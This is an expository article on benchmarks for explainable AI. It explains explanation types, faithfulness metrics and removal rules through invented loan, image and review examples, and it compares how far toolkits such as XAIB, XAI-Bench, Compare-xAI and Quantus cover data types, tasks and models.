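# Flexibility of explainable AI benchmarks: coverage of data types, tasks, models and explanation types

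## What an explanation benchmark measures and what makes one flexible

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. These explanation methods, or explainers, take a model and an input and return an explanation of the model's output. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explainer, at just twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of those papers offered only a few individual examples as evidence that the method worked. An XAI benchmark is a shared procedure, usually software with datasets and models attached, that scores explainers so that people can compare them.

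Most existing benchmarks score one kind of explanation for one kind of model. A flexible benchmark would handle many kinds of data, tasks, models and explanations, but this is hard to achieve.

### Three explanations of one rejected loan

Suppose a bank's model uses three numbers from each loan application (yearly income, existing debts and years in the current job) to compute a rejection score between 0 and 1. The bank rejects anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30,000, debts of 18,000 and two years in the job scores 0.65. (These and all later loan figures are invented.) In the United States, the bank would have to send the applicant an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), both the wording and the purpose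 of the law require those reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision.

Feature importance is an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For example, one explainer returns 0.6 for debts, 0.3 for income and 0.1 for years in the job. This type of explanation is also called attribution or, for images, a saliency map.

Another explainer returns two past applicants from the bank's records. One earned 29,000 and owed 17,000, the other earned 31,000 and owed 20,000, and the model rejected both. The explainer gives no scores, so the reader has to work out what these applicants have in common with the current one. An explanation that consists of data points is example-based. Because this explainer picks existing records rather than generating new ones, it performs example selection.

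The last explainer returns a sentence stating that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been 10,000 higher. This describes a counterfactual, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different output. Because a counterfactual is a data point, it also counts as an example-based explanation, but the explainer may have generated it, so an applicant with exactly those figures may not exist.

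The same types of explanation also apply to data other than tables. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterfactual for a film review. The model rates "The movie is not that bad" as positive, but without the "not" the rating becomes negative. Other types include decision rules, explanations in terms of human concepts (such as how much "stripes" matters to "zebra") and free text.

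Researchers disagree on how to divide explanations into types. Nauta and colleagues use 14 categories and don't give counterfactuals their own, arguing that a counterfactual answers a different question but still takes one of the existing forms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, use five categories and put counterfactuals under examples. The number of explanation types a benchmark supports therefore depends partly on which list is used to count them.

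### From a dataset to a table of scores

Moiseev, Balabaeva and Kovalchuk (2025), in *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, present a benchmark called XAIB and set out the usual workflow of an evaluation. Applied to the bank, it runs like this:

1. A dataset supplies past loan applications. Some of them train the model, and the rest serve as test cases.
2. The benchmark trains a model on the data, or loads one that somebody has already trained.
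3. The explainer receives the model and a test application.
4. It returns an explanation, for instance the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).
5. A metric, which is a formula that turns explanations into a quality score, processes the explanations for all the test applications.
6. The score goes into a results table, together with a record of the dataset and model behind it.

The choice of explanation type affects even the last step, reporting the results. XAIB's *Evaluation results* (2023) has one page for feature importance and another for example selection.

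The table ranks the explainers, not the model. Suppose the bank's model had learned to reject people by postcode. An explainer that listed postcode as the top factor would be correct, but it would look broken to a loan officer, who could not tell from the explanation alone whether the model or the explainer was bad.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and they advise comparing an explainer with a naive or random baseline. If the bank's explainer does no better than random numbers on some metric, either the explainer or the metric has a problem.

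### Substitutes for an answer key

Anyone testing a classifier can compare its predictions with the correct labels, but explanations usually have no ground truth, meaning a reference explanation known in advance. A bank's records show who repaid their loans but not how the bank's model weighed debts against income, and nobody can read that off the parameters of a large neural network.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates ground truth about the data (which features actually drive default) from ground truth about the model (which features moved its output). Most XAI evaluation concerns the model. If the model relies on a spurious correlation, a good explanation shows that reliance.

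Benchmarks have three ways of getting by without the real thing.

With human annotation, loan officers mark the fields they consider decisive, and the metric measures how well the explanation overlaps with their marks. But officers mark what ought to matter, and there is no reason to assume that the model works as they do. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such metrics tend to give high scores to explanations that look plausible to people, and that a truthful explanation of an odd model will score badly.

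Some benchmarks use data or models with a known rule. For example, a researcher can generate artificial loan applications in which everyone whose debts exceed half their income defaults, and everything else is noise. If a model trained on these data is almost perfectly accurate, it has presumably learned the rule, and a good explainer should point to debts and income. Nauta and colleagues describe an image version with artificial flowers, where only the colour of a marked area separates the classes. The reference explanation depends on the model having learned the rule, so they call for checking the model's accuracy before trusting that explanation. A variant avoids this assumption by using a transparent model, such as a short decision tree. The explainer treats the tree as a black box, and the metric compares the explainer's output with the rules the tree follows. However, success on a short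 tree may not carry over to the network that the bank uses.

**Tests that alter the input and watch the output.** These need no reference explanation from outside. The basic quantity, in the notation of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, is

$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output (here the rejection score), $S_j$ is one part of the input, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with that part altered according to a fixed rule, the removal rule. Let the rule be "replace the field with the average over all applicants", and suppose the average applicant earns 36,000 and owes 9,000.

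| Field replaced | New rejection score | Change $e_j$ | Explainer's importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Years in the job | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

One common metric is the correlation between the last two columns, which is 0.996 here, so this explainer does very well. But the result depends on the removal rule. Replacing income with zero might raise the rejection score to 0.97, which would make the importance of income −0.32. If no applicant in the training data had an income of zero, the model's output for that input is weak evidence of how it treats real people. Nauta and colleagues report this as the standard criticism of deletion tests. The metric also requires a number for each field, so it cannot score the second explainer's output, which consists of two past applicants.

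Faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model does, is only one of several desirable properties of an explanation. Nauta and colleagues listed twelve, the Co-12, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes as particularly influential in standardising XAI evaluation. Five of these matter most here. Correctness is their name for faithfulness. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Contrastivity means that an explanation distinguishes one outcome from others, so that the reasons for a rejection differ from the reasons for an approval. Compactness concerns how large the explanation is, and coherence concerns how well it agrees with what people already know and believe.

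### Coverage, applicability and extensibility

Moiseev and colleagues define flexibility as diversity of coverage, so a flexible benchmark should cover as many of machine learning's data types, tasks, models and ways of explaining as possible. This is one paper's criterion, not an agreed standard. The paper introduces XAIB and compares it with five earlier benchmarks, and XAIB comes out as the most flexible. The definition sets no minimum and gives no way to weigh a second explanation type against a third data type. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), Le, Nauta and colleagues surveyed 17 software toolkits with a different scheme. They also recorded data types and explanation types, but added the Co-12 properties and a separate usability score for maintenance, contact with users and documentation.

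"Flexible" can mean at least three things about a benchmark, and XAIB shows why it is worth keeping them apart.

Coverage is what a benchmark tests as shipped. XAIB's coverage of data and tasks is narrow, as its authors say, because it ships with only tabular classification. It covers more explanation types than the five benchmarks in their comparison because it scores selected examples as well as feature importance.

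Applicability is whether users can run the benchmark on their own data and models. XAIB does well here because it accepts any dataset and model that fit its interfaces. According to the XAIB paper, OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark with an online leaderboard, lets people submit a new explainer but not evaluate it on their own dataset and model.

Extensibility is whether someone can add new datasets, models, explainers or metrics without rebuilding the benchmark. Most of the case for XAIB's flexibility rests on it. XAIB was designed with other tasks in mind, and the paper argues that new data types and tasks can be added without starting over. That may well be right, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it, because every experiment uses tabular classification.

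A benchmark might list tables, images, feature importance and counterfactuals among its features and still test counterfactuals only on tables. The useful measure is its joint coverage, meaning the combinations of data type, task, model and explanation type that it tests together. In the XAIB article's experiments, for example, the feature-importance runs used two kinds of classifier and the example-selection runs used a third, so no model was tested with both explanation types.

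### What developers and practitioners need

Someone who has invented an explainer wants to know whether it still works on other datasets, on other models and on text. They need a benchmark with broad coverage and published scores for rival methods. The bank, by contrast, has one model and one set of customers, and wants to try several explainers on them. A benchmark with fifty datasets is of little use to the bank if it cannot load the bank's own data.

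Moiseev and colleagues build their account of users around this contrast and argue that earlier benchmarks served developers and neglected practitioners. One of their results is a reason to take the practitioners' complaint seriously. When they changed the dataset and the model together, the ranking of SHAP and LIME, two well-known feature-importance explainers, reversed on most metrics. This comparison covers only one pair of setups and two explainers, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Still, it gives the bank reason to doubt a leaderboard computed on other people's models.

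The two groups also need different metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues grade metrics by how much they require. The least demanding use only the explanation and the input. Others require observing the model's outputs, altering the input, or altering and retraining the model, and the most demanding require specially built data or models. They consider the more demanding metrics better suited to researchers evaluating a method in general, and usually a poor fit for practitioners with a fixed application. The bank cannot replace its customers with synthetic ones that follow a known rule, and retraining would produce a different model from the one that rejected the applicant.

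### Flexibility and validity

A benchmark could cover every data type and accept every model but still measure the wrong thing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies that tested the metrics themselves and agree that many widely used ones are unreliable and unstable across experimental settings. Moiseev and colleagues caution that their scores are only proxies for interpretability.

Even metrics described as measuring the same property can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues showed that, for any two of three published faithfulness metrics, there are cases where they rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The loan model can reproduce this with two of the three, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both come from work on text, where they delete words; here, we again replace removed values with the average.

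In a variant of this example, the application has a fourth field, monthly repayments, and the model reacts to whichever looks worse, the debts or the repayments. For our applicant they look equally bad, and the rejection score is still 0.65. Explanation A names debts as the reason for the rejection, and explanation B names income. Sufficiency measures how far the rejection score falls when every field except the named one is averaged out, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when only the named field is averaged out, and a large fall is good.

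| | A: debts | B: income |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.65 − 0.54 = 0.11 | 0.65 − 0.44 = 0.21 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.65 − 0.65 = 0 | 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 |

A scores better on sufficiency and B on comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. The debts alone are enough to get this applicant rejected, but removing them doesn't change the decision because the repayments also lead to rejection. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which metric to use, and that only an explanation's purpose and setting can justify one metric over another. Extending both metrics to images, text and regression would make a benchmark more flexible, but the bank would still have to decide which metric to apply to the explanation in its rejection letter.

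## How much existing benchmarks cover

Surveys of XAI benchmarks mostly count coverage one axis at a time, such as how many toolkits support images or how many support prototypes (typical cases that stand for a whole class). Counting joint coverage is stricter, because a toolkit that supports both may have scored prototypes only on images.

### A grid of 108 combinations

To count joint coverage, draw a grid with one cell per combination and mark the cells in which the benchmark runs a test. The example grid has four axes:

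- Data types: tables, images, text and time series.
- Tasks: classification, regression (predicting a number) and part labelling, where the model labels every part of the input, such as each pixel of a scan or each word of a sentence.
- Model access, meaning what the explainer needs: outputs only (O), gradients or internal activations (I), or training data and retraining (T).
- Explanation types: feature importance, selected training cases and counterfactuals.

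That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells, but 31 of them make no sense. An explainer cannot return past applicants without access to the training data, which rules out 24 cells. Part labelling on a table rules out nine, including two of those 24, because nobody needs a model to label an applicant's income and debts separately. That leaves 77 cells.

In the grid below, X stands for XAIB and S for Saliency Eval, the name Moiseev and colleagues use for the code behind a 2020 study of text classifiers. A dash marks a combination that makes no sense, and an empty cell marks one that neither benchmark tests.

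| Data and task | Feature importance: O | I | T | Training cases: O | I | T | Counterfactuals: O | I | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, classification | X | | | – | – | X | | | |
| Tables, regression | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Tables, part labelling | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Images, classification | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Images, regression | | | | – | – | | | | |
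| Images, part labelling | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Text, classification | S | S | | – | – | | | | |
| Text, regression | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Text, part labelling | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Time series, classification | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Time series, regression | | | | – | – | | | | |
| Time series, part labelling | | | | – | – | | | | |

XAIB gets its first mark for LIME and SHAP, which need only outputs from the model, though both also use some sample inputs as reference values. The second mark is for an explainer that returns the most similar training cases. XAIB covers two explanation types and two levels of access, but tests only two of the four combinations. Of the other two, one is impossible and the other is missing from XAIB. The missing one is feature importance from retraining, for instance by training the model again without the income field.

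Together the two benchmarks fill four of the 77 cells, with no overlap. Filling all 77 would take a lot of work. Moiseev and colleagues list the rapid growth in the number of combinations as a limitation of XAIB, because every new dataset or model has to work with all the existing parts, and some pairs are incompatible.

The grid is also crude, because its size depends on who draws it and a mark doesn't show how much testing was done within a cell. Saliency Eval's two cells represent a lot of testing. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network called an LSTM, and the Transformer BERT on each of three datasets. The datasets contained sentence pairs (labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither), film reviews and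 tweets. They ran six explainers on all nine combinations and scored five properties, including faithfulness, agreement with words marked by human annotators, and how well the explanation indicates the model's confidence.

Gradient-based explainers did best overall, but LIME's results better show why benchmarks should test combinations of models and datasets. Averaged over the five properties, on a scale from 0 to 1, LIME came first for BERT on sentence pairs, with 0.809 against 0.201 for random scores. It also beat random scores for the LSTM on sentence pairs and tweets, and for the other two networks on film reviews. But for the LSTM on film reviews, LIME got 0.233 and random scores got 0.343. A benchmark that tested the LSTM only on other datasets, and film reviews only with other networks, would have missed this. LIME's low score may be partly because the LSTM classified film reviews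 poorly.

### Seventeen toolkits in 2022

The usual baseline for coverage is the toolkit survey by Le and colleagues. They found 48 repositories in a GitHub search on 1 December 2022 and added results from a general web search and the NeurIPS conference programme. They excluded software with no metrics for explanations. Of the 17 remaining toolkits, 12 were built for evaluation and five were general XAI libraries that included some evaluation. Two annotators labelled each of the 86 metrics by data type, explanation type and Co-12 property.

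Eleven of the 17 toolkits supported images and nine supported tables. One toolkit supported graphs, one supported time series, and none supported video or the user-item tables used in recommender systems. The toolkits covered five of the 13 explanation types on the survey's list. Thirteen toolkits supported no explanation types other than feature importance and heatmaps.

The metrics were even more unevenly spread across explanation types. Le and colleagues counted 52 for heatmaps, 51 for feature importance, seven for localisation (marking a region without grading its parts), two for prototypes and two for decision trees or rules. These counts add up to more than the total of 86 because many metrics apply to more than one type. Heatmaps are feature importance laid out in two dimensions, and Le and colleagues treat localisation as feature importance with only two values, so nearly all the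 metrics test some form of feature importance.

Their survey also contains a joint count, which is more informative than the totals. The table shows how many of the twelve Co-12 properties have at least one metric.

| Explanation type | Images | Tables | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Localisation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decision trees or rules | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
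| Prototypes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four data types and all five explanation types have some coverage, but eight of the 20 combinations have none. Only six combinations have metrics for correctness (faithfulness). The prototype metrics work only on images. In the loan example, one explainer returned two past applicants from the bank's records, and no toolkit in the survey had a metric for that kind of explanation for tabular data.

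This table omits time series because, although the Quantus toolkit accepted them, Le and colleagues found no metric that explicitly supported them. One toolkit therefore covers time series if each axis is counted separately, but none does if the axes are counted together.

Only five toolkits came with datasets that had ground-truth explanations. Five of these datasets were for graph classification, four for reading comprehension, two for classifying tables, one for classifying images and one for regression.

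These counts are somewhat uncertain because the documentation rarely stated which data and explanation types a metric supported, so the annotators had to work it out from the code and from the papers that introduced the metrics. The search also missed XAIB and Saliency Eval, which are not among the 17 even though their code had been public since October 2022 and 2020, respectively.

### Six benchmarks side by side

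*Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* compares fewer projects in more detail. Moiseev and colleagues included only projects that call themselves benchmarks for XAI methods and have open source code, which left five earlier benchmarks from 2020 to 2022, plus their own. The table shows their entries as published.

| Benchmark | Data types | Tasks | Source of ground truth | What users can run |
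|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Eval | Text | Classification | Human annotation | Specific datasets |
| XAI-Bench | Tables | Classification | Synthetic data | Synthetic tests |
| Compare-xAI | Tables | Classification | None | Hard-coded tests |
| OpenXAI | Tables | Classification | Coefficients of a logistic regression | Specific datasets and models |
| M4 | Text, images | Classification | None, or synthetic and approximate substitutes | Data and models that work with the PaddlePaddle library |
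| XAIB | Tables, "more will be implemented" | Classification, "more will be implemented" | None | Any compatible datasets and models |

According to one paper, all five earlier benchmarks test only feature importance. The paper also calls XAIB the broadest existing XAI benchmark because XAIB has metrics for six of the Co-12 properties.

XAIB leads in explanation types and in what users can plug in, but it covers fewer data types than M4 and ties with the other benchmarks on tasks, since planned additions don't count as coverage.

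### Checking the surveys against the original papers

Only three projects appear by name in both surveys: XAI-Bench, Compare-xAI and OpenXAI. The surveys disagree about the first two, but the benchmarks' own papers resolve most of the disagreement.

**XAI-Bench.** Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, built this benchmark to solve a problem with removal rules. Replacing an applicant's income with the average over all applicants can produce an unrealistic person, for example someone with huge debts and an ordinary income. It would be better to use the income one would expect given the applicant's other figures. On real data that expectation is hard to estimate, but Liu and colleagues generate their tables from known probability distributions, so they can compute it exactly. In the simplest case, with two normally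 distributed features scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and with correlation $\rho$, the rule is

$$E[x_1 \mid x_2] = \rho\, x_2$$

If debts are two standard deviations above average and their correlation with income is 0.5, the removed income becomes one standard deviation above average instead of zero.

Liu and colleagues used the benchmark's five metrics to compare seven explainers with random scores. Most explainers became less faithful as the features became more correlated. LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90 percent when the correlation reached 0.99. The metrics also ranked the explainers differently. In one experiment with a neural network, the explainer breakDown came first on monotonicity, which measures whether adding features in order of importance changes the output by growing amounts. It came last, below random scores, on agreement with exact Shapley values (a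 feature's average contribution over all combinations of the other features).

Moiseev and colleagues wrongly list XAI-Bench as classification only. Liu and colleagues, who created XAI-Bench, set up the model as a regression model and say they "also implement" classification. They simulated two real datasets, on wine quality and forest fires, and treated both as regression problems. The error matters for coverage because XAI-Bench supplied the only regression dataset in the survey by Le and colleagues.

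Le and colleagues correctly list XAI-Bench's data as tables for regression and classification, but elsewhere they mistakenly write that its faithfulness metric explicitly supports only images. The experiments that Liu and colleagues present for XAI-Bench all use tabular features. When Le and colleagues tried to run one metric from several toolkits on an image of a handwritten digit, they left XAI-Bench out because it would have needed significant adaptation.

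*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark modelled on software testing. It collects small tests from the literature, each with a dataset, a model and a pattern that a correct explanation should show. In one test, the model predicts 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play the same role, so the explainer should give them equal importance. Belaid and colleagues run each test once, with the explainer's default settings, because they think most users do this.

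Five of the eight tests described in the appendix of the Compare-xAI paper use a regression model, although Moiseev and colleagues classify the benchmark as tabular classification. Another test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to check whether the explainer assigns no influence to pixels that never change. Le and colleagues associate the benchmark's tests with images, text and tables. The appendix describes tests on images and tables but none on text, though the paper's shortlist includes a test with many word tokens.

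Whether the MNIST test makes Compare-xAI an image benchmark depends partly on how one defines the term, because the network in that test receives the pixels as a plain row of numbers, like a row of a table. XAIB also has a dataset of small digit images, which Moiseev and colleagues count as tabular. This seems reasonable, since a test on a row of pixels shows little about explainers that rely on the spatial structure of an image.

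Compare-xAI also has gaps, and they distort its overall score. Belaid and colleagues sort the tests into five categories and define the overall score as the average over the categories. But not every test applies to every explainer, and explainers were eligible for an average of 12.3 of the 22 tests. Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, has scores only for fidelity and stability, and its overall score is 74.2%. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, has scores in all five categories and an overall score of 79.3%. Its overall score would be 92.8% if only fidelity and stability counted.

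The published scores even count some failures as missing results. LIME scored zero for fragility, the category that tests whether a deliberately deceptive model can fool the explainer, but its overall score of 82.0% averages only the other four categories. Including the zero would lower LIME's score to 65.6% and move it from above Kernel SHAP to well below it.

The finding that all earlier benchmarks test only feature importance depends on which projects count as benchmarks. Moiseev and colleagues never mention Quantus, a Python toolkit of evaluation metrics. Their rule probably explains the omission, since Quantus presents itself as a toolkit. *EXACT* (2024), a paper on another benchmarking platform, distinguishes less sharply between benchmarks and toolkits, listing Quantus with OpenXAI and XAI-Bench as "evaluation platforms and toolkits".

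Including Quantus would slightly weaken the finding that benchmarks before XAIB covered only feature importance. "Almost only" would be safer. Le and colleagues credit Quantus with five explanation types, more than any other toolkit in their survey. Three of these are feature importance, heatmaps and localisation. Only three metrics cover the other two types. One measures the size of a prototype explanation, and two are for decision trees or rules. Dembinsky and colleagues describe Quantus as limited to feature importance. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether three metrics count as support.

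Le and colleagues' finding that Quantus also covered six of the Co-12 properties weakens the claim that XAIB is the broadest benchmark. This comparison is uncertain, however, because the two surveys assign metrics to properties differently. Le and colleagues put XAI-Bench's faithfulness metric under correctness, while Moiseev and colleagues put it under completeness.

### What had changed by 2026

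Researchers have published far more evaluation metrics than the toolkits contain. Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They counted over 400 metrics and merged them into 41 families with similar methods.

The literature covers explanation types more evenly than the software does. Twenty-five families apply to feature importance, and researchers have used 15 with example-based explanations, which here include counterfactuals. Dembinsky and colleagues think another ten could be adapted to examples. The 2022 toolkits therefore had few tests for examples at least partly because existing tests had not been implemented. For free-text explanations, researchers have used only two families, and 15 more might be adaptable.

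The families also vary widely in popularity. One family, which compares explanations with a known ground truth in the data, has 119 references, while the median family has five. A family that appears in a single paper counts as much towards the 41 as a widely used one.

Dembinsky and colleagues did not count by data type, because they think most metrics do not depend on the data's format. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026), a review from August 2026, tests that assumption for time series. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and narrowed 589 distinct repositories to six frameworks described as supporting time series, compared with one in the 2022 survey.

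Only three of the six benchmarks contain evaluation metrics: Quantus with 36, time_interpret with 17 and XTSC-Bench with 11. XTSC-Bench takes all of its metrics from Quantus, and Quantus and time_interpret share one, so together they contain 52 distinct metrics. Of these, 44 can be used on time series, six work only on images, and two were originally made for time series.

The assumption holds in the sense that most metrics will run, but it is less clear whether their scores mean much. Peter and colleagues point out that some metrics assume each feature contributes independently. In a heart recording, neighbouring moments depend on each other, and so do the signals from different electrodes. The two specialised metrics compare an explanation with a ground-truth mask of the relevant stretches, which only synthetic datasets provide in the frameworks reviewed. Explainers have a similar problem,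 as only 16 of the 51 in the six frameworks were designed for time series.

### What each benchmark ships and what it accepts

The table below corrects the published comparisons where the original papers contradict them, and adds Quantus and the two newer time-series frameworks that have metrics. The middle column describes coverage, and the last describes applicability and extensibility. An entry in the last column means only that the software accepts such input, not that anyone has checked the resulting scores.

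| Benchmark | Ships | Accepts from users |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency Eval | Text classification with three kinds of neural network; feature importance | No documented route for new data or models |
| XAI-Bench | Synthetic tables; regression and classification; linear models, decision trees and neural networks; feature importance | New synthetic data, including imitations of a user's own table |
| OpenXAI | Synthetic and real tables; classification; feature importance | New explainers |
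| Compare-xAI | Mostly small tables, plus one test on digit images; regression and classification; feature importance | New explainers and tests |
| M4 | Image and text classification with neural networks; feature importance | New explainers; image or text data and neural networks that work with PaddlePaddle |
| XAIB | Classification of small tables; feature importance on two kinds of model, selected examples on a third | Any dataset, model, explainer or metric that fits its interfaces |
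| Quantus | 36 metrics, nearly all for feature importance; no datasets with ground-truth explanations in the 2022 survey | PyTorch and TensorFlow models; images, tables and time series (no text as of 2022) |
| time_interpret | 17 metrics; three synthetic and two clinical time-series datasets | PyTorch models |
| XTSC-Bench | 11 metrics from Quantus; synthetic time series and two public archives with 158 datasets | PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn models |

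## Data types: tables, images, text and other inputs

Testing an explanation by removing parts of the input requires choosing what counts as a part and what to replace it with. In tables, columns are usually the obvious choice of parts, but images, sentences and heart recordings have no ready-made parts. Finding a suitable replacement is hard for every data type. Both choices can change which explainer ranks highest in a benchmark.

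The removal formula from the first section, $e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$, applies to every data type. $S_j$ is the set of input positions that are altered. In a table, it usually contains one column. In an image, it may contain one pixel or a whole region, and in a time series, it may contain one measurement or a window of them. In text, it contains one or more tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

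### One formula on a loan, an image and a review

For the loan applicant from the first section, replacing income with zero instead of the average turned its importance negative. Suppose also that the rejection score would fall from 0.65 to 0.25 if the debts were zero. (All the numbers under this heading are invented.)

| Field replaced | With the average applicant's value | With zero |
|---|---|---|
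| Debts | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 | 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Income | 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 | 0.65 − 0.97 = −0.32 |

This applicant's income counts against them when compared with the average applicant's, but in their favour when compared with no income at all. Both statements are true of the model, but they answer different questions. Zero is also a more realistic replacement for debts than for income, because many borrowers have no debts.

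Now take a 3 by 3 image with a bright vertical line, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A simple line detector subtracts the average of the six outer pixels from the average of the middle column, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table shows the importance of a single pixel under three removal rules.

| Pixel replaced | With black (0) | With the image's average (0.4) | With white (1) |
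|---|---|---|---|
| One in the line | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| One outside it | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The pixels in the line matter most when the test replaces pixels with black, but the dark pixels around the line matter most when it replaces them with white. An explainer that highlights the line would therefore pass the test with black and fail it with white, even though the model and the explanation are the same.

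The size of the part also matters. Suppose a second detector outputs 1 if at least two of the three middle pixels are bright, and 0 otherwise. Blacking out any one pixel leaves the output at 1, so every pixel gets an importance of 0. Blacking out the whole middle column gives that column an importance of 1.

For text, we can reuse the film review "The movie is not that bad", which the model rates as 0.70 positive. A test can delete a word or replace it with a mask token, which models such as BERT learned during training to treat as a hidden word.

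| Words removed | Deleted | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| "bad" | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |

In "The movie is not that bad", deleting "not" leaves a complaint, so "not" ranks as the most important word. If words are masked instead, "bad" ranks first, because a model trained on many reviews may fill the blank in "The movie is not that ___" with "good". Removing both words has less effect than removing "not" alone, because "not" only matters when there is something to negate. Single-word scores cannot show this interaction, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) runs the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests separately for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, replacing the removed text with mask tokens.

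A benchmark can also change a dataset's data type. XAIB, the benchmark in *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, takes its digits dataset from the Python library scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's *load_digits* page, the dataset has 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 16. XAIB treats each image as a table row with 64 columns. The order of those columns does not affect a standard support vector machine, one of XAIB's two models for feature importance. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make the digits unreadable to people but would not change the model's predictions.

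### Altered inputs that resemble no training data

A photograph with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in most training sets. If the model's output drops, the square may be covering evidence the model was using, or the model may be reacting to the square itself.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of replacement for deleted pixels affects explainers' scores. They tested more than 15 feature-importance explainers on over 2,000 images, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their metric, deletion, first replaces the pixels that an explainer rates most important, and gives a better score the faster the model's output falls. The replacements included fixed values, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the explainers changed substantially from one replacement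 to the next, both for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Picard and colleagues prove that the problem exists even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding noise $\xi$ to it changes the output by $w_i \xi$, regardless of $x_i$. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9. The second pixel appears more important when they are set to zero, which changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9 respectively, but the first appears more important when 0.5 is added to each, which changes the output by 1.0 and 0.5.

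The best explainer therefore depends on the removal rule, so a benchmark that uses only one rule favours some explainers over others. With zeros, explainers such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, get the best deletion score. With uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, score best.

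The opposite test, insertion, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable across 11 replacements, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. Picard and colleagues think that insertion mostly gives high scores to explainers that get the model back to a recognisable image quickly. They also found that existing replacements that removed more information produced stranger images, and even a generative model that filled in the gaps didn't resolve this trade-off. Their own replacement is an image optimised for each model so that it activates nothing in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but it means that the removal rule differs from model to model.

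**Time series.** Some tests replace the part of a signal that an explanation marks as important, then check whether the prediction changes. The replacement value can itself be evidence for a class. Suppose a classifier uses a vibration sensor to distinguish running machines from idle ones. Replacing part of the signal with zeros is strong evidence against "running" but confirms "idle", so a perfect explanation of an "idle" prediction would fail the test.

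Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such differences between classes on four public datasets with two kinds of neural network. Their metric, the degradation score, alters the time points twice, once starting with the most important ones and once with the least important:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least}} - q_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

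Here $q_i$ is the predicted probability of the original class after $i$ alterations. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels some of the damage that any alteration would do. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the order made no difference.

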